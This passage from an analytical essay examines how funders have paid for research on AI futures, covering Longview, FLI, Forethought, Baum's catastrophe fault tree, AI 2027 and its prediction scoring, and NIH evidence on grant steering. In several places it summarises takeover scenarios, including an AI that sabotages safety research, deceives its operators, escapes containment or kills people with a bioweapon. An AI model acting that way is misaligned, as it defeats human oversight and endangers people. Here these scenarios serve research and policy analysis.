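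Open Philanthropy looked for much the same things in its call on AI governance. Longview's other demands were more unusual. It wanted proposals to focus tightly on extreme power concentration rather than AI safety, present inequality or technology policy in general, and to produce "useful outputs in months rather than years". Applicants also had to consider AI much more capable than that of mid-2026.

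### Which studies do these terms favour?

A lawyer might want nine months to draft a law that makes government agencies keep records of their AI agents' actions. Her project addresses one mechanism, has an obvious product, and might change what a legislature does. An economist would find it harder to justify spending three years studying who would own what in a fully automated economy. His subject is relevant because it falls under political economy, but his results would arrive late and he would struggle to say who would use them.

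Robin Hanson's plan would probably have been too slow for Longview and had the wrong focus, because it began with a year of collecting data and assumed that nobody would take control. A study of how an AI might escape its developers would also be a poor fit, because Longview counts AI safety as an adjacent issue. So most of the money for studying futures where an AI system takes control has to come from elsewhere.

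Longview asked for a project proposal of only 300 words. This makes it easy for newcomers to apply, but it is too short for a complicated argument about the future, so reviewers have to rely more on the applicant's record and on how crisp the idea sounds. For universities, Longview capped overheads at 10% of direct costs, compared with the Future of Life Institute's 15% of the grant. A think tank or a new nonprofit may find Longview's cap easier to accept than a university would.

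Longview said it was open to long projects, expected many grantees to change course, and might renew successful grants at a larger size. It could therefore fund a long study in stages if the study produced something useful early.

Longview admits that it has no detailed forecasts of how power concentration would unfold, and that its current understanding is probably partly wrong. Those are good reasons to fund slow, basic research, yet foundational research is only one of the call's twelve areas and is subject to the same demand for speed. The best argument for speed is the five-year horizon. If the decisive steps might come by 2031, a three-year study uses up more than half of the time available. But if a funder mostly buys quick defences, most of them will address threats that people had already thought of by 2026.

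In late November 2026, almost five months after the deadline, Longview's page on the call listed no awards, and none seem to have been announced elsewhere. Longview planned to assess proposals as they came in, so it may have made grants it hasn't published.

### No AGI, one AGI or several

Funders rarely ask applicants how many powers would exist in the future they study. The Future of Life Institute did in a smaller call, which it opened in February 2024 and described in *Realising aspirational futures*. The institute asked for designs for global institutions that could keep the world stable with no AGI projects, one, or several. It used a stronger definition of "AGI" than usual: a system better than every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

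The Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* considers worlds with no AGI, one AGI and several AGIs. It argues that the world should have no AGI until somebody can show that it won't take control or cause a catastrophe. A single AGI is dangerous even if it obeys its operator perfectly, because the operator would become so powerful that other states might try to destroy it. The great powers would therefore have to build it together, or a new institution would have to take charge of it as soon as it existed. With several AGIs, somebody has to maintain a balance of power and decide who gets how many votes, and the institute asked, for example, whether Vanuatu should count for as much as Japan.

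Applicants could propose a design that worked for any number of projects, but the institute encouraged them to pick the future they preferred. Six applicants won. The sorting in the last column of this table is rough because some designs could fit more than one case.

| Researcher | Design | AGI projects |
|---|---|---|
| José Villalobos Ruiz | A treaty that bans misaligned AGI, drawing on the law of other dangerous technologies | None until safe |
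| Joel Christoph | A UN body that enforces a moratorium and then runs an international project | None, then one |
| Haydn Belfield | One shared facility for the most advanced training, with a separate agency to monitor everyone | One |
| Justin Bullock | An agency in which governments work with the leading companies | One or several |
| Joshua Tan | A network of publicly funded laboratories in many countries | Several |
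| Katharina Zuegel | A certificate for ethical AI, modelled on Fair Trade | Any number |

The Future of Life Institute (2024) reported 130 entrants for this call and a companion call on AI and development. According to the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the companion call drew more than 100 submissions, which would leave fewer than 30 for this call. Each winner got $15,000, for a total of $90,000, barely more than the grant to Formation Research. Winners had about two months between the public announcement in July and the September deadline for their papers. Most of the papers are now on the institute's website.

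That isn't much time or money for designing a world government, so nobody should expect a finished plan. But the institute did get a cheap comparison of very different answers to one question.

The designs also show why research on one dominant power is hard to separate from research on many. Anyone who proposes a single world project has to explain what would stop its managers from becoming dictators, usually by dividing power between them and others. Belfield gave training to one body and inspections to another, and Christoph guaranteed the major AI powers seats on the executive council. Those who want several projects have to explain what would stop one from pulling ahead, which probably takes inspections or limits that all of them accept.

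So a study of how to keep several powers in balance is also a study of how to stop one from taking control, which makes it more valuable. With the invented weights from the earlier budget example, a study that was as helpful in each future as the study specialised for that future would have a weight of 1.1, almost twice that of the better of the two specialised studies. In practice it would probably be somewhat less helpful in each.

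### Should the West have a single AGI project?

Some people think the United States and its allies should merge their AGI projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to stay ahead. It would also pool their computing power, which could give the United States a longer lead over China and so more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. A single project could have the government's best protection against spies, with fewer separate systems to defend.

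Forethought finds counterarguments to almost all of these arguments. Companies also compete to look responsible, and regulation could restrain the worst racing. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Politicians would find it hard to pause the project if they had justified it as a way to beat China. It might also grow so large that it had more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

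The effect on power is clearer. If the project had no rivals, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to notice a secret loyalty and a reason to expose it. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have worse AI. A president could also work more closely with one project than with five. Careful design could reduce these dangers, for instance by requiring the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But the people in charge could later drop such a rule, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

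Forethought's researchers conclude that it's very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if regulators can't restrain several companies, or if China can't keep up.

They could also be wrong about how the dangers compare. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having several projects means a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 5% chance that a small group seizes power, and that merging them changes these to 7% and 9%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the merger makes things worse, because the total risk rises from 15% to 16%. If rule by a small group is only half as bad as an AI takeover, the merger makes things better, because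 the weighted total falls from 12.5 to 11.5. The break-even point is where rule by a small group is three-quarters as bad, so two funders who agree on every probability could still want opposite policies if they disagree about how bad such rule would be.

Another argument for a merger is that it will happen anyway, so people should make sure it happens well. One reason to expect a merger is that training might become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that this depends on revenue as well as cost. If building AGI costs $1 trillion and the market is worth $3 trillion, two projects could split the market and both make a profit, but if the market is worth $1.5 trillion, only one could.

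Another reason is that the leader's AI might improve itself until nobody could catch up. Governments could limit this by making the leader sell its rivals the models it had trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train its best one. They can also get involved without taking over, for example through the kind of contracts they use for defence. Forethought still thinks a merger is plausible.

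Forethought has since looked at wider versions of the question. *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. Both are works in progress, and their author doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research, so a funder who thinks the question matters could fund further work on it.

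### When safety measures concentrate power

Many proposals to prevent an AI takeover would concentrate control over AI. A licensing body could decide who may train large models. A ban on open release would keep the best models inside a few companies, and a secure national project would concentrate control even more. If an aspiring dictator captured one of these arrangements, it would give him much of the control he needs, so funders who pay to reduce the risk of an AI takeover could increase the risk of a human one. Longview sees this danger in its own programme, because tools that detect secret loyalties could also help a state control how companies train their models. Applicants have to take that into account.

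*AI-Enabled Coups* argues for sharing advanced AI between independent groups. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues, in a deliberately one-sided way, that it is dangerous to let a single project develop advanced AI first. Even so, it acknowledges that centralisation may be the best option available, because high safety standards are harder to coordinate among many developers.

Safety measures differ in how much power they create. Audits for secret loyalties and better protection against theft are useful whether there is one project or several. A central project could be limited to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and be required to share models close to its best with competing companies. Or several companies could stay separate but need approval before training anything much more capable. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement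 matters more than the number of projects.

I find this persuasive as a guide to what to fund, but less so as reassurance.

A government that can limit a project's powers can usually extend them later, and the temptation to do so would be greatest just when the AI became most useful. So it is worth funding research on who appoints the inspectors, who can overrule them, and what happens if the project ignores them. Longview already asks applicants whether their work could make an AI takeover more likely. Funders of technical safety could similarly ask who would gain power if a proposed measure were adopted.

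## When is it worth paying for a detailed account of one path?

Path-specific studies come in two forms. One is a diagram of the routes by which AI might cause a catastrophe, showing every event each route requires. The other is a month-by-month account of one route, written like a history. The Future of Life Institute put $100,000 into a diagram in 2015. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 14 times as much to the team behind *AI 2027*, the best-known account of the second kind.

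### A diagram of many routes

Seth Baum, who runs the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, led the 2015 project. Risk analysts usually start with data on past accidents, but he had none. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, quotes him as saying, "Computers have never taken over the world and killed everyone before."

So he used fault trees, which engineers use to study nuclear power plants. A fault tree has the disaster at the top and its possible causes below, with gates connecting them. At an AND gate, everything below has to happen. At an OR gate, any one event is enough. This small example uses invented numbers and assumes that the events are independent:

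| Event | Causes | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a self-improving AI | New software design (30%) OR brain emulation (10%) | 37% |
| Containment fails | | 50% |
| The AI has unsafe goals | Safeguards before launch fail (40%) AND safeguards during its growth fail (50%) | 20% |
| **Catastrophe** | All three of the above | **3.7%** |

At the OR gate, the chance that neither route produces the AI is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, so the chance that at least one does is 37%. At an AND gate, the chances multiply.

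An influence diagram also shows decisions, with an arrow from each decision to the events it affects. If a review board could halve the chance of the software route, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 3.7% to about 2.4%.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), which acknowledges the institute's grant, contains the full tree. The tree has six conditions, all necessary for a catastrophe. Superintelligence has to be possible through self-improvement, somebody has to build the AI that starts the process, and containment has to fail. People's attempts to give the AI safe goals also have to fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Five possible actions, including review boards and more safety research, influence parts of the tree.

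While drawing the tree, the two researchers realized they didn't know whether an AI needs safeguards both before launch and during its growth, or whether one kind is enough, so they labelled that gate "AND/OR?". In the small example, if both kinds are necessary, the chance of unsafe goals rises from 20% to 70% and the chance of catastrophe from 3.7% to 13%. A funder might learn more from settling that question than from refining any of the percentages.

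According to its summary, the project would also estimate how likely each step was, when it might happen, and how much each action would help. The 2017 paper has none of these estimates, because Barrett and Baum thought rigorous ones would take a lot more research. The tree would need many of them, since safety research alone could affect it at 30 separate points. Without the estimates, a funder can see where each action might help but can't tell which one to pay for.

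Kumar also lists two workshop papers from 2016, one classifying the ways AI could become dangerous and one on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI. The team had about 100 pages of a planned book and meant to use the model to analyse a debate between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

For $100,000 this is a reasonable return, and parts of the tree have aged well. One route begins with a "self-improvement specialist", an AI that is below human level at most things but talented at coding and AI research, which is close to what the leading companies are now trying to build. Someone who had to pick a single route in 2017 might easily have picked brain emulation, as Robin Hanson did in *The Age of Em*. But the tree has no dates, and all its routes run through a self-improving AI that becomes strong enough to dominate the world. It leaves out the possibility that people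 slowly lose their influence to many ordinary AI systems.

### One route, month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI gets steadily better at coding and speeds up the company's own research. Early in 2027 China steals its best model, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. By December OpenBrain has a superintelligence. Staff have meanwhile found signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

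The story then has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI builds up robot factories for two years, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company uses a few months to switch to a safer design, and the design happens to work.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained its main assumptions in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). When the team started writing, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, thought that AI mostly lacked the ability to work on long tasks, and that training could supply it. The scenario also assumes that automated research leads from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, that rivalry with China makes it hard to stop, and that training gives the AI goals nobody intended. When they published, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but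 their median estimates were later.

The work took over a year. The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped everything and started again. During the last nine months, three people worked on it full-time.

Most of the funding that the team has announced came after publication. According to the AI Futures Project (2025), the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, it needed $1.9–4.7 million to hire up to five people and keep going until the end of 2026. By September 2025 it had $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, and the fund had offered to match the next $500,000. (The grant and the match together probably make up the $2 million or so that the fund recommended that year.)

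These donors could judge a finished scenario that about a million people had visited online, which is much easier than judging a proposal. The appeal described a donation as a bet on the team, so they weren't paying for another particular scenario either. The team's plans included blog posts, policy advice and more of its four-hour exercises in which players act out roles such as the US president or the head of an AI company. Neel Nanda, a Manifund regrantor, made a token donation although he expected AI to progress substantially more slowly than in the story. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, also gave a little of his own money, but he had been unimpressed by an early preview, so a funder who had to decide based on the preview might have said no.

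### Ten steps at 80%

A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If each step is 90% likely, the chance is 35%. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and some were unlikely. Lifland recalled that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the story's AI ends up with.

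Details make a story more convincing even as they make it less likely. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to correct them.

The whole story has an 11% chance of coming true, but a study of it can be useful even if some steps don't happen. If the ten steps are independent, the chance that at least eight happen is 68%, so a lesson that still holds when any two steps don't happen is about six times as likely to apply as one that needs all ten. Protecting AI models from theft, for example, makes sense whether or not the AI later turns out to have the same goals as OpenBrain's. However, some steps matter more than others. If AI progress stalls at step three, the account of the remaining seven is of little use.

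Leaving out unlikely events doesn't keep a story from being wrong either. Lifland gave the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include it. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%, so a story that leaves it out is more likely to be wrong than right. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises.

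Working out the details also makes authors notice their assumptions. The team spent some time trying to write a good ending in which the world slowed down long enough to make AI safe even if that proved very difficult, but they couldn't come up with politics that seemed realistic. The ending they published relies on luck, because a slowdown of a few months turns out to be enough. A funder who hopes for a long pause could take this as a sign that somebody needs to work out how one could happen.

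AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040*, which describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast, a low probability is less of an objection, but every step must still be one that a real government might agree to.

A detailed account also makes it easier for readers to find gaps. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why OpenBrain's AI can make its successor loyal when people couldn't do the same. Lifland answered mainly that the AI puts in perhaps a thousand times as much good thinking. Filan also asked why a superintelligence would wait two years before taking over, and Lifland said the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. Readers would be unlikely to ask either question about a general argument that AI might take over.

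### Checking the story against events

Some evidence suggests that stories like this can be accurate. In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". The AI Futures Project says he correctly predicted chatbots made from language models, models that cost over $100 million, and models that reason step by step. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says someone who missed the date on the 2021 story could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but Alexander helped write *AI 2027*. One success also doesn't show how often such stories come true, and people mostly forget the ones that fail.

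*AI 2027* is easier to score because it has so many numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked the first year, and the team has since checked part of the second:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
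| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over other companies, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

They summarised the numerical predictions as a pace of about 65%, where 100% would mean that events were keeping up with the story. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which would move this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

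The score depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. A plain average gives 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Some of that improvement may come from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 coding test on which the story had done badly.

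In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the story. Three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated coding had already moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April. By November all the authors thought that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

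A funder can learn from this record, but it supports some parts of the story much better than others. Measuring pace only makes sense if events are following the story's course, faster or slower than predicted. A figure like 75% speed can't describe whether China has merged its AI projects. The predictions that have come due are also mostly about money, chips and test scores, and any forecast of rapid progress would have included similar ones. The secret goals, the vote and the takeover, which make the story distinctive, are all still in the future.

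Outside checks broadly agree with the writers' own grading of the story, which makes that grading more credible. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that *MIT Technology Review* found the story largely right about revenue, electricity use, data centres, coding and hacking, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. Until a few weeks earlier, an independent tracker by the consultant Johannes Haus, which splits the story into 66 testable claims, had put progress at about 70% of the predicted level.

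The numbers also let outsiders find mistakes. Two critics found errors in the team's forecasting model, and the team corrected some of them. A funder who pays for a scenario should probably insist on dated, numerical predictions, particularly for the first two years, and set aside some money for someone else to score them.

### Paying for several paths

One detailed path can focus everyone's attention on a single future. *AI 2027* offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland found the entries less exciting than he had hoped, and he was disappointed that so little good work built on the original. A funder who wants contrasting paths may have to commission them.

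The Foresight Institute funded detailed accounts of two paths in AI Pathways, a pair of reports by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. One follows "Tool AI", in which developers build powerful systems that assist people and have little ability to act alone. The other follows "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which many groups develop technologies that protect people and help them coordinate. The institute chose these futures because people often mention them but rarely describe them in detail, and it didn't argue that they were the most likely.

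That is a sensible way to choose if likelier futures already get plenty of attention, but it has a drawback. AI companies are putting much of their effort into agents that act for their users, so the Tool AI path needs somebody to change their course, and the report is most useful if it can show who would do that and why. Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts such as Vitalik Buterin, and some of the institute's own staff gave views on d/acc. People who already like a future may be better at describing it than at finding its flaws. The institute tried to correct for this cheaply by having the forecasting site Metaculus post questions about milestones in each future and offering $5,000 for the eight people who wrote the best comments.

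The Centre for Future Generations covered a wider range with its five scenarios, which it meant as a stress test for policies. For example, a ban on releasing powerful open models helps in one of the futures below and does harm in the other two. In one ending of "Plateau", hackers strip safeguards from an open model and set off a wave of cyberattacks, which the ban might have prevented. In the other ending, cheap open models help keep AI available to everyone. In "Big AI", the United States moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake scandals, and a few companies end up in control. Better cyber defences would help a great deal in the future with the cyberattacks and do little damage in the other two.

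This kind of comparison requires several scenarios that make different mistakes, but the people who write them tend to know each other. The Centre for Future Generations consulted independent experts and also exchanged ideas with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. This probably made the scenarios better but less independent of each other.

### Defining AI by its effects

A funder can also avoid choosing a path. Open Philanthropy's 2020 *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* covers grants meant to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", which it defines as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition assumes no particular design or set of abilities. Even a few narrow systems would count if countries used them to automate parts of their nuclear command and accidentally started a large war as a result.

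The main advantage of such a definition is that it doesn't go out of date. Open Philanthropy wrote its definition two years before ChatGPT came out, and it needs no changes now. The definition also let the funder support very different projects under one heading. The account lists 37 grants since 2015, and 22 of them went almost entirely to AI governance. One was the Hanson grant, so a funder with a general definition can still pay for a study of one particular path.

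But the definition gives little help with deciding what to do. Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals, and for many possible goals it couldn't tell whether success would be good or bad. Stricter rules in America and Europe might make AI safer, or they might hand the lead to countries with lower standards. It called this "sign uncertainty" and showed with an example why it is worse than an ordinary risk of failure:

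- A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each.
- A second $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of success, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is 20 units, at $50,000 each.

Open Philanthropy favoured grants that would be useful in many futures, such as research on how AI might develop, training for people new to the field and better advice for governments. This was a good choice in 2020, when the field was small and few people knew what advanced AI would look like. It works less well for a funder who has to take a position on a particular law.

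Much of the uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm comes from not knowing which path AI development will take. Suppose strict rules would do 100 units of good if a country's companies are far ahead, and 100 units of harm if a rival is close behind. A funder who thinks the two cases equally likely would calculate an expected benefit of zero. A detailed account of one path at least helps the funder see which fact to check, in this case the size of the lead. The fictional company OpenBrain can slow down for a few months partly because it starts well ahead of the other American companies. When Lifland and Kokotajlo looked at the real companies, they found a lead of two months at most, so a company that slowed down alone would probably lose it. By November 2026 they and their colleagues were calling for all the companies to pause together.

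## Does the money decide what gets studied?

Grants pay salaries, so funders partly decide who can work on AI futures. A large enough grant might also persuade an established researcher to change topics. Researchers who depend on a few funders might avoid work those funders would dislike, even if nobody tells them to.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Grants clearly let some people and organisations do work they couldn't otherwise afford. Studies of other sciences suggest that targeted money moves established researchers to new topics, but only slightly, for a few years and at great cost. The evidence for self-censorship is mostly private remarks. Funders may also have helped marginalise broad strategy research, but there are several other explanations, and nobody seems to have separated their effects.

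### Paying people to do the work

Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that by 2023 Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants to reduce extreme risks from AI. The money paid for training, fellowships, conferences, independent researchers and new organisations. They write that it allowed the funder to express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. When the field began, it had no degree courses or established careers that funders could use to judge people, as medical funders can.

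A medical researcher who loses a grant competition usually still has a university job and can apply to another agency. Someone who wants to spend a year writing AI scenarios may have no such job and no other funder to apply to, so a single rejection could end the project.

Redwood Research is a good example of how much this kind of money can do. Open Philanthropy gave it $25.4 million from 2021 to 2023, and the FTX Future Fund also gave it a grant. The first grants came before Redwood had its research programme on AI control, so the funders were choosing the researchers, who then chose the topic. By 2023 those researchers had worked out the programme, which looks for ways to get useful work out of an AI safely even if the AI is trying to deceive its operators.

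It's harder to say what would have happened without a grant. Campos and Schiff discuss Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which some people think helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant made little difference to progress but may have given Open Philanthropy a say in the company's approach to safety. That reply is plausible for a laboratory with rich backers, but much less so for a new nonprofit with one possible donor.

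A funder's choice of topics can also decide who gets to be a researcher. In 2011 a study found that white researchers were nearly twice as likely as Black researchers to win grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2018 another team changed the applicants' names, had the proposals scored again, and found no apparent racial bias in the scores. Research Professional News' *Black applicants more likely to propose work in ‘underappreciated’ research topics* reports that a group of NIH scientists attributed part of the gap to Black researchers more often applying to work on topics that the agency tended not to fund. Reviewers could treat every applicant fairly and still shut some people out by preferring certain topics.

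Something similar may happen in AI governance. People who draft policy frameworks and run courses in cities such as Lagos and Nairobi often work without salaries or contacts among funders. The critic who wanted written scoring guides for grants also estimated that American AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate, and that funders' staff include about four people with a research background for every advocate. He suspects that the staff favour people like themselves. The ratios fit that suspicion, but they would also fit if more researchers than advocates applied.

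### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best measurements of how money affects what established researchers study come from medicine. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own ideas, but it also issues targeted calls, each offering about $2–3 million for research on a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. NIH staff say they use these calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, which is roughly what a philanthropist does by asking for studies of a neglected AI future.

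Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. He first measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. In the method he used, the similarity of two documents *a* and *b* is

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

where *w*(*j*, *a*) is the weight of topic *j* in document *a*. The weight is larger if the document mentions the topic often and smaller if the topic is common everywhere. Two papers that both keep mentioning a rare virus therefore get a high score, while two that both mention "cells" don't.

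Then he looked at who applied. In his model, a scientist applies if the money she can expect to win is worth more to her than the trouble of applying. The expected money depends on the size of the call and the number of rivals, and the trouble grows as the topic gets further from her past work. If scientists ignore well-funded calls on unfamiliar topics and apply to modest ones on familiar topics, changing direction must be hard for them.

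The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) describes a study in which the amount of money on offer had much less effect on whether scientists applied than their closeness to the call's topic did. Being among the closest 1% of scientists had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the price from an earlier version of the paper. To move a scientist by one standard deviation, a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. (That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year.)

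One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, while an average one would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would need the prospect of four times the funding to be as willing to do the HIV-like project as the dengue one. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's work would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH's common types of grant pay.

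He also checked whether winning changed what researchers did. NIH reviewers score a proposal alongside others in the same branch of science, but it competes for an institute's money with proposals on the same disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of winning if one institute has more to spend that year. He compared such proposals and found that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the goals of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

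In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They matched applicants with comparable scientists who hadn't applied, and tracked how close each scientist's papers were to the text of the call. Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but winners didn't move detectably faster than unsuccessful applicants.

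One explanation is that writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators, and that rejected applicants continue the work with other money. In that case, a call influences many more people than it funds. Another is that the applicants were already moving towards the topic, so the call changed very little. The matching can't rule this out, because a scientist's plans don't appear in her past papers. Myers's comparison isolates the effect of the money better, because it relies on differences in NIH budgets that had nothing to do with the scientists.

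If writing proposals changes people's interests, longer applications might change them more. Somebody who wrote 15 pages for the Future of Life Institute in 2015 probably thought much harder about AI safety than somebody writing 300 words for Longview would about power concentration.

### Would AI researchers cost as much?

The average research project in the Future of Life Institute's first grant round got $149,000 in total. If Myers's prices for redirecting research applied, this would have been far too little to get an established laboratory to change direction. That is consistent with Open Philanthropy's later worry that some grantees had relabelled their existing work.

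These prices probably don't apply directly to research on AI futures. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, and an economist who switches from trade to AI has no comparable equipment to replace. Scientists who dislike a targeted NIH call can instead apply for an ordinary NIH grant on almost any subject. People who study AI futures have fewer funders to turn to, so they may be more willing to adapt. The NIH also often picks topics that scientists have been avoiding, whereas many researchers already want to work on AI.

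Those differences all suggest that it would take less money to get researchers to switch to AI. However, researchers also avoid changing subjects because they have spent years becoming experts, and that applies to economists and philosophers too. Students have much less expertise to give up, so training them may be a cheaper way to build a field than converting professors, though neither study tested this.

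Targeted calls cost more, but Myers found that more productive scientists apply for them, which may more than offset the extra cost.

### Do papers follow grants?

The compiler of the history dataset on AI safety tried to compare funding with research directly. For each research direction, he added up the recorded grants and counted papers on the preprint server arXiv by keyword search. If the whole field produced *r* papers per dollar, a direction with *M* dollars and *P* papers has a ratio of *P*/(*rM*), where 1 is average.

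Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had a ratio of about 37, with only $1.04 million in grants in the dataset. By contrast, governance and agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal agents, both had more money than you would expect from their papers.

| Research direction | Recorded grants | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1.04M in total | 69 in 2021, 657 in 2025 |
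| Training models on human preferences | None | 25 in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 |
| Governance | $0.4M in 2018, $18.4M in 2023 | Below average for the money |
| Tests of what models can do | None before 2024, then about $97M | Near average for the money |
| All AI safety | $764M in total | 351 in 2021, 3,813 in 2025 |

The funding data is too incomplete for the interpretability ratio to mean much, so these figures are only weak evidence that research and grants have little to do with each other. The ratio would fall to about 1 if the true spending were $38 million instead of $1 million. The compiler left out the $50 million that Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised from investors, because investors expect a return. The data also excludes the salaries of interpretability researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of the grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025.

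Interpretability papers also grew no faster than AI safety papers as a whole, increasing 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025 compared with almost 11-fold. The counts depend on the search terms. When the compiler stopped searching for the bare word "interpretability", which is common throughout machine learning, the count of interpretability papers fell severalfold.

Papers are a poor measure of governance output because a policy group might spend its money on briefing officials, drafting laws and writing reports that never appear on arXiv. The dataset's rise in governance funding from $0.4 million to $18.4 million is also less dramatic than it looks. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, more than the dataset's governance figures for 2018 and 2020–2023 combined (about $34 million).

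The row on human preferences is probably the most informative. It covers a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. The method began partly as safety research, then became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Once companies had a product to improve, philanthropists didn't need to fund the work, and it produced 1,777 papers in 2025 with no recorded grants.

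Money may decide a great deal about what gets studied, and much of it comes from companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. It also argues that company research tends to favour alignment and testing before release, and pays less attention to problems such as bias once people are using a model.

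A philanthropist could respond by funding what companies leave out. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) tries to work out what the companies are likely to study. It adds that a funder should ask whether the research could do harm and who is well placed to do it, and suggests that universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability. If funders follow this kind of advice, grants and papers should be spread differently across topics, because the money would go where there was least research. A low number of papers per dollar could then be a sign that funders were choosing well.

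### Do funders discourage disagreement?

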